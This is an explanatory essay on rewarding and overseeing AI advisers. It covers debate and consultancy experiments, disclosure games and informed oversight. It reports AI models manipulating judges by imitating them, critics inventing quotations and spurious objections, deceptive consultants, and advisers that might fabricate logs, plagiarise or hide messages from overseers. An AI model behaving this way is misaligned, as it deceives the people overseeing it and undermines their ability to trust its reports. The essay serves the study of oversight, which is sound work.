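The surviving message may not be the best one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which the overseer chooses between actions 0 and 1. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing. The overseer initially prefers action 0, but the full evidence favours action 1. One cheap message supports action 1, a second cheap message refutes the first, and a third refutes the second but costs 100 to send. A copy that sends the first message expects another copy to refute it, which would lose the sender 1. Sending the third message would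 avoid that loss but cost 100. So the copies send nothing, and the overseer wrongly chooses action 0.

The loss in this example is only 1. If the right action were worth 1,000, some copy would defend the truth, because doing so would earn it a net 900. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the overseer never loses more than some measure of the cost of defending the correct information, but they haven't yet.

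### An evaluator that has already thought of everything

These results assume an ideal Bayesian overseer with unlimited computing power. The marginal-value reward therefore seems to pay only for private information, but it excludes derivations, including checkable ones, solely because of this assumption.

A real overseer does learn from derivations. If it hasn't read its files, a message that merely restates them will change its recorded action and earn a reward. The equilibrium is also less secure, because the argument that another copy will refute a misleading message assumes that the copy can find the refutation. When the search is long, it may not, even if it has all the necessary facts.

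The overseer can avoid paying for what it could derive itself by using its thinking budget before it records the first action. It may also need to think again after each message, because new facts make new derivations possible. Suppose it has reached 0.7 from its files, receives the log, and hastily moves to 0.8 when the files and the log together justify 0.9. The next copy can earn 0.053 bits, or $53 at $1,000 a bit, by finishing the calculation. If another round of thinking costs $10 and would bring the overseer to 0.9, it should do that before inviting the next message. After a message that barely changes its estimate, there is usually less left to work out, and it may be cheaper to invite the next message without thinking further.

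## What debate and consultancy experiments show

Real overseers haven't drawn every conclusion their files support, and they can misread an argument, so only experiments can show how much they learn from a better-informed adviser. Researchers have run many such experiments with debate and consultancy, usually to find out whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger AI system. Most weren't designed to separate new facts from reasoning the judge could have done alone, but several report enough to do so roughly.

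### The two protocols, move by move

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe both protocols in detail. The judge receives a question with two possible answers, one of them right. A debate then goes as follows:

1. The judge states a probability for each answer.
2. Two debaters, who must defend opposite answers, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
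3. The judge comments, asks questions and revises the probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. Each debater replies in turn.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge ends the debate. The judge's last probabilities are the verdict.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the *consultant*, who has to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The judge doesn't know which one the consultant is defending. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge can get as much argument per round as in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

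The judge is rewarded for accuracy, while the experts are rewarded for persuading the judge. The judge scores log₂ p, minus 0.05 for each extra round, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer. A debater or consultant scores the logarithm of the judge's final probability for the answer it had to defend, whether or not that answer is right.

Later experiments vary these rules. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and in *open debate*, one of the two debaters chooses its answer. In *proposer–critic debate*, one model writes a solution and a second model comments on it.

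### What the judge could have done alone

Experimenters give the judge a disadvantage in two ways. They may create an information gap by hiding from the judge a text that the debaters can read, or a computation gap by showing everyone the same problem and choosing a judge that reasons less well than the debaters.

Whether the debaters have a text the judge can't see or everyone has the same material, the useful measure is the judge's accuracy with their help minus the accuracy the judge would reach alone in the same time. With a hidden text, the time hardly matters. A judge who hasn't read a short story can't work out how it ends by thinking for longer, so a quick guess is a fair baseline. With shared material, a quick guess is too low a baseline, because a judge who has another hour may find everything the debaters would have pointed out.

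### Judges who cannot see the text

The main hidden-text experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Michael and colleagues used hard questions about science-fiction stories and recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, as experts and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human experts in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and both people and AI models as judges.

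| Experts | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 50% figure for 2023 comes from the judges' opening probabilities, which were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Khan and colleagues measured the baseline directly by asking judges to answer without help. In their experiment, debate raised human judges' accuracy by 28 percentage points and consultancy raised it by 18. The judges could not have worked out the plots by thinking longer, so nearly all of this gain came from private information that reached them.

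Michael and colleagues also report the judges' gains in bits, the unit used for payment in the software example. Debates between people gave the judge 0.09 bits a round over an average of 2.7 rounds, or about 0.24 bits in total. Consultancies with people gave only 0.01 bits a round over four rounds, even though the judges picked the right answer 74% of the time. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always states 74% confidence gains 1 − H(0.74) = 0.17 bits. These judges gained less because they were too often sure of wrong answers, which lowers the log score sharply. By the same calculation, the debate judges, who were right 84% of the time, could have gained 0.37 bits. An overseer that acts on its probabilities should therefore measure its gain in bits as well as in accuracy.

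Khan and colleagues made their experts more persuasive by having a model write several arguments and a second model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the selection, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) relates this drop in accuracy to judges' tendency to agree more often with a stronger consultant.

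### Verified quotations

The judge can't see the story to check claims about it, so both experiments let the experts quote it. In Khan and colleagues' version, a program marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the text exactly. They tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. The judge can then rely on a verified sentence being in the story, but still has to decide what it implies.

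Khan and colleagues tested the effect of removing either the quotations or the arguments. Judges were less accurate when experts could only argue, because experts with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges were most accurate when experts could only quote, but the AI judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

A verified quotation can still mislead by omission. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage.

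Verification is also limited to what an expert can point to. Khan and colleagues note that knowledge in a model's weights may be hard to cite. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that if a debater's claim rests on a rule of thumb that worked across all its training data, the judge can't check the claim without going through that data.

### Judges who can see everything

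Debate has helped less reliably when judge and debaters share the same material. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of gap using nine sets of questions, three with an article hidden from the judge and six without. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When an article was hidden, judges also did better with debate than alone, though not as well as they would have done if shown the article. On the other six sets, debate gave little or no advantage over a judge answering alone.

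They also warn that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. But when the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison with newer models. A proposer writes a solution to a programming or logic problem and argues for it. In debate, a critic also reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The judge, which can see the problem and the solution throughout, decides whether the solution is right. Neither side has to defend a position that it believes is false. (Elasky and colleagues also mention a much earlier disappointment. In 2022,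 Parrish and colleagues tried short debates between people on hard reading questions, and the judges' accuracy did not improve significantly.)

The results use *macro-F1*, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column is in percentage points.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain of debate over consultancy |
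|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Debate helped in only three of the five pairs, although the debaters were better than the judges at solving the problems in all five. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at grading solutions than a judge that saw only the problem and the solution, while in the other two it graded about as well as that judge. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed correct verdicts from debates and found that judges in the successful pairs had done their own checking at least 91% of the time, compared with between 16% and 53% in the unsuccessful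 pairs. Judges in the unsuccessful pairs had checked more often when there was no critic. With a critic, they tended to summarize its opinion as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairs.

Everything the critic could correctly point out followed from the problem and the solution, which the judge also had, so none of it was private information. The gain of 7 to 16 points is therefore the value of the critic's computation. It is less clear how much of that computation the judge could have redone. Gemini 3 Flash solves only one logic problem in eight, so it probably could not have found many of the critic's objections within a similar budget. Qwen3.5-35B solves nearly two thirds of its programming problems, and might have found more of the objections if it had used the critic's tokens to check the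 solution again. Elasky and colleagues controlled for the amount of argument on the programming problems by adding a second consultant, which did not close the gap. But an overseer deciding whether to pay for a critic needs to compare a judge assisted by the critic with a lone judge given the critic's budget.

The critic's first message produced nearly all the gain. In the successful pairs, full debates and debates that stopped after the opening statements led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. An overseer that only needs a verdict can pay for one critique and leave out the rebuttals.

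*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also includes a judge that answers alone, partly to identify questions that weaker models can solve without help.

### Judges who may already know the facts

A third kind of experiment uses questions about facts that the debaters probably learned in training, with no hidden document. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

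In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and the consultant. The questions were about ten developments in science and technology that few non-experts know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose human judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge answered before and after the debate.

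| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debate and could still be persuaded by the wrong side. The same debate can therefore supply information that one judge lacks but another mostly already has.

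The human result is encouraging but less decisive than it looks. The debate group started at 41.3%, which is worse than chance, so much of its gain came from correcting false beliefs. People who heard a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages are based on 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final difference of about 9 points has a standard error of nearly 8. Another group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate and before discussing it together. This gain points the same way, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

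An overseer with a search engine could look up many of these facts, so they would not be private. The right baseline would then be the overseer's accuracy after searching for as long as the debate took.

### The agent score difference

Judge accuracy depends partly on which answers the advisers choose to defend. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) give the extreme example of a judge that believes whatever it hears. Current models usually choose to defend the right answer, so this judge would be very accurate even though it gives them no reason to be honest.

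They propose measuring the incentive directly. In one run, an adviser defends the true answer, and the judge finally gives that answer the probability p₁. In another run, an adviser defends the false answer, and the judge gives that one p₀. The *agent score difference* is

ASD = log p₁ − log p₀.

If the judge believes the truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.29. A judge that believes everything believes both with probability 1, so the difference is zero. In a debate where identical debaters speak at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript, so p₀ = 1 − p₁ and the measure depends only on the judge's confidence in the truth.

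The experiment used 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as advisers, some of which had a calculator. To avoid infinite scores, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a version of the Brier score:

−[(p₁ − 1)² + p₀²] + [p₁² + (p₀ − 1)²] = 2(p₁ − p₀).

The table's last column is therefore half the score. It shows how much more the judge believes an adviser that defends the truth.

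| Protocol | Agent score difference | p₁ − p₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Consultancy did far worse than the judge answering alone, which confirms that it is a weak comparison for debate. Debate did best, but the judge had already reached 87% to 90% of that score before the debate began, because it could do most of the calculations itself. The judge's average confidence in the right answer rose only from about 0.81 to 0.85.

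The measure doesn't subtract what the judge could derive without the debaters. Suppose the software update has a fault and the judge hasn't read the files. Reading them would raise its probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.7, so debaters who only restate the files raise the score difference from zero to log₂(0.7/0.3) = 1.22 bits. To exclude this gain, an overseer should finish its own derivation first and then subtract the score the judge reaches alone.

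Even with the baseline subtracted, the measure does not show whether an adviser discloses what it knows. It compares an adviser that defends the truth with one that defends a falsehood, but an adviser can defend the truth and still withhold its best evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The measure is an average, so it may hide rare failures, and it relies on models that lie on request, which may not lie as well as a model with its own reasons to deceive.

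### A fact that only one debater holds

In the hidden-text experiments, both debaters could read the story, but an overseer's advisers may not have the same information. Suppose one debater argues that the update has a fault and the other that it is sound, and only one of them has the private log. The judge has read the files and starts at 0.7. As before, the log would move the judge to 0.9 with probability 2/3 and to 0.3 with probability 1/3.

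A debater that wants to win shows the log when it supports its side and hides it otherwise. If both debaters have the log, one of them always gains by showing it, so the judge gets all 0.275 bits. If only one has it, the judge doesn't see the log when it hurts that debater's side. When the overseer assigns sides at random, the debater shows the log half the time, whatever the log contains, so the judge gains only half as much information on average.

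| Who holds the log | Judge's average gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Both debaters | 0.275 |
| One debater, and the judge knows that it does | 0.275 |
| One debater, and the judge doesn't know | 0.138 |
| A consultant, and the judge doesn't know | 0.138 |
| One debater, and the judge believes its unchecked claims about the log | −0.355 |

In the first four rows, the judge can confirm that a log is genuine once someone shows it. In the second row, the judge learns as much from silence as from disclosure, because a debater with a favourable log would have shown it. In the last row, nobody can check the log, but the judge believes its holder anyway. The holder then always reports that the log supports its side, so a sensible judge would ignore the claim and gain nothing from it.

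For the private fact itself, debate with an uninformed rival is no better than consultancy, because the rival can't supply a missing passage it has never read. The rival can still expose bad reasoning from the shared files. It can also ask whether a log exists and why nobody has produced it, which might move the judge from the third row to the second.

Barnes told Filan that winning a debate is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raises the relevant criticisms, and that the debaters would probably be copies of one model. Copies have the same knowledge in their weights, but they have the same documents only if the overseer provides them. An overseer that controls both debaters should therefore give each of them every private document. If an outside seller has a private fact and won't share it with a rival, the overseer has to check it some other way.

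### What winning pays for

A reward for winning a debate doesn't measure how much the judge learned. If one debater receives r and the other receives 1 − r, the total is 1 whether the judge learned the log's contents or nothing. An overseer that wants to know whether the debate was worth running has to separately measure how much the judge learned.

The way the prize is divided can also reward the wrong things. Suppose the judge gives the whole prize to the side it thinks is more likely to be right. If the judge hasn't read its files and starts with a 0.5 probability that there is a fault, the debater who says there is one can win just by restating those files. If the judge has read them and starts at 0.7, that debater wins unless something changes the judge's mind. A log that raises the probability to 0.9 then earns the debater nothing extra, even though it contains new information. A log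 changes who gets paid only if it moves the probability below 0.5, for example to 0.3.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reward in training. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to solve maths problems and to criticize solutions. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The solver was rewarded with the share of votes in its favour, and the critic with the rest. Training never used the correct answers.

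Without a critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge, for instance by inserting comments that imitated it, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The judge alone solved 66.7%. The solver had no private facts, so the developer was rewarding computation, and got a model that solved more problems than the judge could on its own.

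The critic's reward was less well designed. A critic earned almost nothing for confirming a correct solution, but 0.25 for winning two of the eight votes with a spurious objection. Even when one version of the instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to object. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, although the judge could have looked them up. An automatic check of quotations, as in the hidden-text experiments, might have stopped this with little computation. Critics with no word limit won almost every time because the judge favoured longer answers, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues more generally that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as one.

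An overseer can improve the division in two ways. It can read its files before the debate, so that debaters no longer sway it by restating them. It can also pay by the judge's final probability, as Michael and colleagues did, instead of by the verdict. Suppose the judge starts with a 0.7 probability that there is a fault. The debater arguing for a fault then earns log₂(0.9/0.7) = 0.36 bits more by showing a log that raises this probability to 0.9. If the log would instead lower it to 0.3, the rival earns log₂(0.7/0.3) = 1.22 bits more by showing it. Each debater now has a reason to disclose any log that favours its side, but the reward still depends on what the judge believes rather than on what is true.

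## Checking that claimed private information is real and new

An adviser that earns more by changing the overseer's belief can do so by making things up. In the last debate example, a debater gained 0.36 bits by showing a genuine log that raised the probability of a fault from 0.7 to 0.9. If the judge believes claims it can't check, the debater could gain the same amount with an invented log. An adviser can also present old material as a discovery, such as a conclusion from the overseer's own files or a finding from somebody else's public report. The overseer has to check a claim against the world to catch an invention, and against everything the adviser might have read to catch old material.

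### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it does not itself change the sender's payoff and the sender could have sent it whatever the facts were. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that games with such messages always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the message is unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores it. If there are two possible decisions and the sender prefers the same one whatever the facts are, no equilibrium is informative. A seller that always wants the overseer to install an update is in this position, so the overseer should give no weight to its unsupported claim that a private test went well.

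*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an adviser's interests only partly agree with the overseer's, the adviser reveals only a range that contains the truth. Suppose the severity of a fault is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the adviser wants the overseer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the overseer's estimate and the one that side wants. The most the adviser can credibly reveal is whether the severity is above or below 0.3, which leads the overseer to estimate 0.65 or 0.15. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the adviser wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the adviser wanted the estimate to be only 0.02 too high, it could credibly identify which of five ranges contains the severity. If it wanted the estimate to be 0.25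 or more too high, it could credibly reveal nothing.

Paying by outcome aligns the adviser's interests with the overseer's. Under update scoring, for example, an adviser who invents a log that moves the overseer from a correct probability of 0.7 to 0.9 loses 0.222 bits on average. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium even when nobody can check the claims, but so is babbling, in which the adviser's reports carry no information and the overseer ignores them. Checking facts therefore matters most when the overseer has to pay before the outcome is known or will never see it.

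### Evidence the overseer can verify

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who may withhold data about a product or be as vague as he likes, but can't make a false report, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. This is called *verifiable disclosure*.

Suppose a seller wants the overseer to think that an update is sound. The seller has run a private test with four equally likely results, which justify probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 that the update is sound. If every seller stayed silent, the overseer would estimate 0.5, so sellers with results of 0.6 or 0.8 would do better by disclosing them. Once they do, silence implies a result of 0.2 or 0.4, and the overseer's estimate after silence falls to 0.3. A seller with 0.4 now prefers to disclose too, so the overseer estimates 0.2 when it hears nothing. Economists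 call this process *unravelling*. It works for any number of results, because the best result in a silent group is always better than the group's average.

Milgrom proves that in every reasonable equilibrium of this game, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer's decision, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. Milgrom acknowledges that the proof relies on a strong assumption. In effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

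### When an adviser can safely stay silent

An overseer often doesn't know whether its adviser has any evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that in several earlier models, unravelling fails when it is uncertain how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the best-known of these, Dye's 1985 model, in which a seller with bad news can hide among sellers who have no news.

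In the example, suppose some sellers never ran the test. If the overseer could identify these sellers, it would estimate 0.5 for their updates. The table shows which results the other sellers hide.

| Chance that the seller ran no test | Results that sellers hide | Overseer's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None that matter | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.49 |

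When half the sellers have run no test, the overseer learns 0.048 bits on average, compared with 0.077 if everyone with a result disclosed it. Sellers with the worst result gain by hiding it even when very few sellers have run no test. If only 1% had run none, the overseer would estimate 0.21 when a seller stayed silent, so a seller with a result of 0.2 would still do slightly better by hiding it.

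An overseer that runs its own AI adviser can remove much of this doubt by keeping a list of every document it gives the adviser and every result the adviser's tools return. If the list includes a test log that the answer doesn't mention, the overseer can assume the worst about the log or read it. It can't make such a list for an outside seller, or for what an adviser learned in training.

Unravelling can also stop because of disclosure costs, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that these must outweigh the benefit of disclosing. Suppose every seller has run the test, and disclosing a result is as bad for the seller as a 0.05 fall in the overseer's estimate. A seller with 0.4 would still gain by disclosing once silence implies 0.3, so the outcome is the same as before. If disclosing were as bad as a 0.15 fall, that seller would lose by disclosing, and unravelling could stop with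 the two worst results hidden.

A yes-or-no decision gives sellers another way to hide bad results. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unravelling relies on a receiver who responds to slightly better news with a slightly better action, and many receivers have only a few possible actions. If the overseer installs any update with more than a 0.45 chance of being sound, all four kinds of seller can stay silent. The overseer estimates 0.5 and installs the update, so sellers with good results gain nothing by revealing them. It would have rejected half of these updates if it had known the results. The overseer could avoid this by refusing to install anything without a test result.

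Finally, the overseer may not have time to read everything. Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which a salesman, facing a buyer who can take in only some of his data, shows the most favourable items. If an adviser has a hundred independent test runs and the overseer can read ten, the overseer will see the best ten and should assume that each of the other ninety is no better than the worst of those. An overseer that picks the ten at random gets a fairer sample.

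### Why novelty is harder to judge

Verifiable evidence can show that a claim is true without showing that it is new. Novelty is difficult to reward because of what Christiano calls the *informed oversight* problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the general case, in which an overseer controls an adviser's reward, but the adviser may have chosen its answer using thoughts the overseer never had. This can happen even if the overseer is smarter than the adviser.

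In Christiano's plagiarism case, the overseer asks for an original critical analysis and gives the adviser a library to work from. The overseer can look at only a small part of the library when it sets the reward. Suppose there are a million books, and the adviser rewrites an obscure one in its own words. If the overseer has time to compare the analysis with 1,000 random books, it has a 0.1% chance of including the right one. Reading ten times as fast raises that chance to 1%. The overseer must know every source the adviser drew on to be sure that the work is original, even though the adviser needed to find only one book worth copying. A text search will quickly find copied sentences, but it is much less reliable for a reworded argument and useless for a source outside the library.

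Arbital gives examples in which more intelligence doesn't help. An adviser solves a Sudoku puzzle and shows the overseer only some of the numbers. The overseer can find solutions itself, but if the puzzle has many, most won't match the adviser's numbers, so it can't tell whether those numbers belong to a complete solution. In another example, the overseer wants cat pictures with no hidden messages. It can't distinguish a clean picture from one with a well-hidden message, so it has to give both the same reward.

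A comment on Arbital's page notes that these examples differ in what the adviser can prove. The adviser can justify its Sudoku numbers by showing the full solution, and an overseer can easily reward it for doing so. A hidden message is a short proof that a picture isn't clean, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. Similarly, anyone who finds the copied book can quickly prove plagiarism, but no document proves that a work is original. An overseer can therefore ask an adviser to prove that a private log exists, but to check novelty it has to look for evidence against the claim or pay somebody else to look.

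If an adviser looks things up as it works, the overseer can check the record of what it opened. This helps less when the adviser memorized the source in training, because nobody can reliably trace an answer from the weights back to a particular book.

### Rewarding each explanation once

Christiano suggested asking the adviser to explain its answer, and basing its reward on the overseer's opinion of the answer plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. But an honest explanation can lower the overseer's opinion. Suppose an essay that seems original earns 10 points, a known copy earns zero, and an explanation that reveals a new method of copying earns 5. An adviser that copies an essay using a new method gets 5 points if it explains what it did and 10 if it keeps quiet.

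Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes two changes. The overseer scores the answer before reading the current explanation, but can use all earlier ones. It then rewards the explanation only for information it couldn't have worked out from what it already knew. The first time an adviser copies an essay and explains how, it gets 10 points for the essay and 5 for the explanation. The next time, the overseer recognizes the method and gives no points for either. Because the developer trains the adviser on each answer separately, the adviser has no reason to withhold an explanation now to protect its later rewards.

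This has the same effect as updating the baseline after every answer, so the adviser is rewarded for each fact only once. It works only if the overseer can generalize. If an adviser explains that it rewrote a certain book, and the overseer learns only to look out for that book, the adviser can repeat the trick with other books. Saunders acknowledges that the method fails for deceptions that have no general explanation. Training would also be harder because each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. And an adviser may learn to deceive before it learns to explain the deception well enough for the overseer to follow, which would leave the overseer unprotected until then.

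In the example, an honest essay earns 10 points and a new method of copying earns 15 with its explanation, so the adviser also has a reason to look for new methods of copying. The comment on Arbital's page raises a similar concern about any reward that includes a payment for information. If the adviser also chooses the action, it will favour actions that give it a lot to explain. An overseer could separate the jobs by having one adviser write the analysis and paying another for any undisclosed source it finds.

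### Four checks

No single check can establish that a claim is both true and new, but an overseer can learn a lot by combining several:

1. Ask for the source of each important fact, and fetch it directly instead of accepting the adviser's copy.
2. Give a fresh copy of the overseer the files and the public sources, but not the claim, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion within the stated budget. Then show the claim to another copy and ask it to derive the claim or find it in print.
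3. Rerun the adviser without the item that it says is private, and see whether its answer survives.
4. Choose some claims at random and compare them with the world, for example by opening the machine's log or repeating the test.

Asking the adviser for sources makes some of its claims verifiable. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) lists several ways to get an AI system to give answers that people can easily verify, including evidence-gated prompting and provenance traces. An evidence-gated prompt might tell the adviser to leave out anything it can't support, and a provenance trace might record where each statement came from. Like the quotations in debate, a genuine source can still mislead by omission. The source may also be public, in which case the information isn't private.

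In the second check, the unaided copy sets the baseline, and the other copy looks for a proof or a matching publication.

| What the copies and the source show | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The unaided copy reaches the claim | Redoable computation |
| The unaided copy fails, but the other copy proves the claim from the files | Checkable computation |
| The unaided copy fails, but the other copy finds the claim in a public source | A borrowed finding |
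| Both copies fail, and the overseer fetches a genuine log that contains the fact | A private fact |
| Both copies fail, and the adviser names no source | A private fact, knowledge from training, a derivation too hard to check or an invention |

Only the unaided copy's success is strong evidence by itself. If the copy fails, it might have succeeded with a slightly larger budget, and a failed search for an earlier publication is weak evidence that there is none. A borrowed finding may still have some value because it saved searching, but the overseer shouldn't pay for it as private information.

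The overseer can test whether a piece of information affected the answer by removing it. Suppose the adviser gives a 0.9 chance of a fault and cites its private log. If its forecast falls to 0.7 without the log, the log accounts for the difference. If the forecast stays at 0.9, the log didn't affect it, and the adviser must have some other basis for it, perhaps a pattern from training. The overseer can also swap in a log that points the other way, which should lower the forecast to, say, 0.3. An AI model's answers vary from run to run, so the overseer should run each version several times.

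This test can give a false alarm when two items contain the same fact. If the adviser has the log and an email that summarizes it, removing either one leaves its forecast unchanged, though both are private. The overseer should remove them one at a time and then together. The test can also wrongly credit the log, because an adviser that notices it is missing may lower its forecast to make the log seem important. A forged log passes as easily as a genuine one, since an adviser that believes it, or pretends to, will change its forecast when the log is removed.

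An outside seller usually won't let the overseer rerun its system. The overseer can still run the test by deleting the alleged fact from the seller's answer and giving the remaining text to a fresh copy of itself. If the copy's estimate rises from 0.7 to 0.9 even without the fact, the seller's wording caused the rise, or the same fact appears elsewhere in the text.

### How often to check

Comparing claims with the world usually takes more resources than any other check, so an overseer will want to do it rarely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Occasional checks put the adviser somewhere between them, because it can lie but may be penalized for it.

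In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty." If a lie earns G when it succeeds, and the overseer detects it with probability q, withholds the payment and imposes a penalty P, then lying loses money on average when

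(1 − q)G − qP < 0, or P > G(1 − q)/q.

Suppose an invented log moves the overseer's belief from 0.7 to 0.9, and the overseer pays immediately, valuing the advice by its own final belief. At $1,000 a bit, the adviser earns $168 for the invented log. The table gives the penalty at which an adviser with nothing to report would expect to break even by inventing a log.

| Share of claims checked | Penalty if every check exposes a lie | Penalty if half of them do |
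|---|---|---|
| 50% | $168 | $504 |
| 10% | $1,512 | $3,192 |
| 1% | $16,632 | $33,432 |
| 0.1% | $167,832 | $335,832 |

The adviser must not know in advance which claims the overseer will check. With an outside seller, the deposit limits the penalty, so it also sets the lowest safe rate of checking. If checks wrongly reject 1% of genuine facts, an honest adviser earning $168 a claim loses about $1.68 a claim on average at any of these rates, but when checks are rare the loss comes as one very large fine.

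The same inverse relation applies when the overseer pays for forecasts with a scoring rule but can observe only some of the outcomes. Suppose that, after the adviser has answered, the overseer picks one question in ten at random and finds out whether the update had a fault. If it pays ten times the usual price on that question and nothing on the other nine, the expected payment for each possible report is the same as before, so honesty is still optimal. The adviser with the log still averages $275 a question, but its deposit rises from $1,585 to $15,850.

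Rare checks with large penalties work less well on an adviser that learns by trial and error. In the library example, the overseer has a 0.1% chance of finding the copied book, so a copy worth 10 points needs a penalty of at least 9,990. An adviser that copied 693 times would have an even chance of never being caught. Estimating the average reward for copying to within one point would take about 100,000 attempts, because almost all the information comes from the few attempts the overseer catches. A more capable adviser might work out the average without experiencing the penalty, but only if training has already made it care about its average reward.

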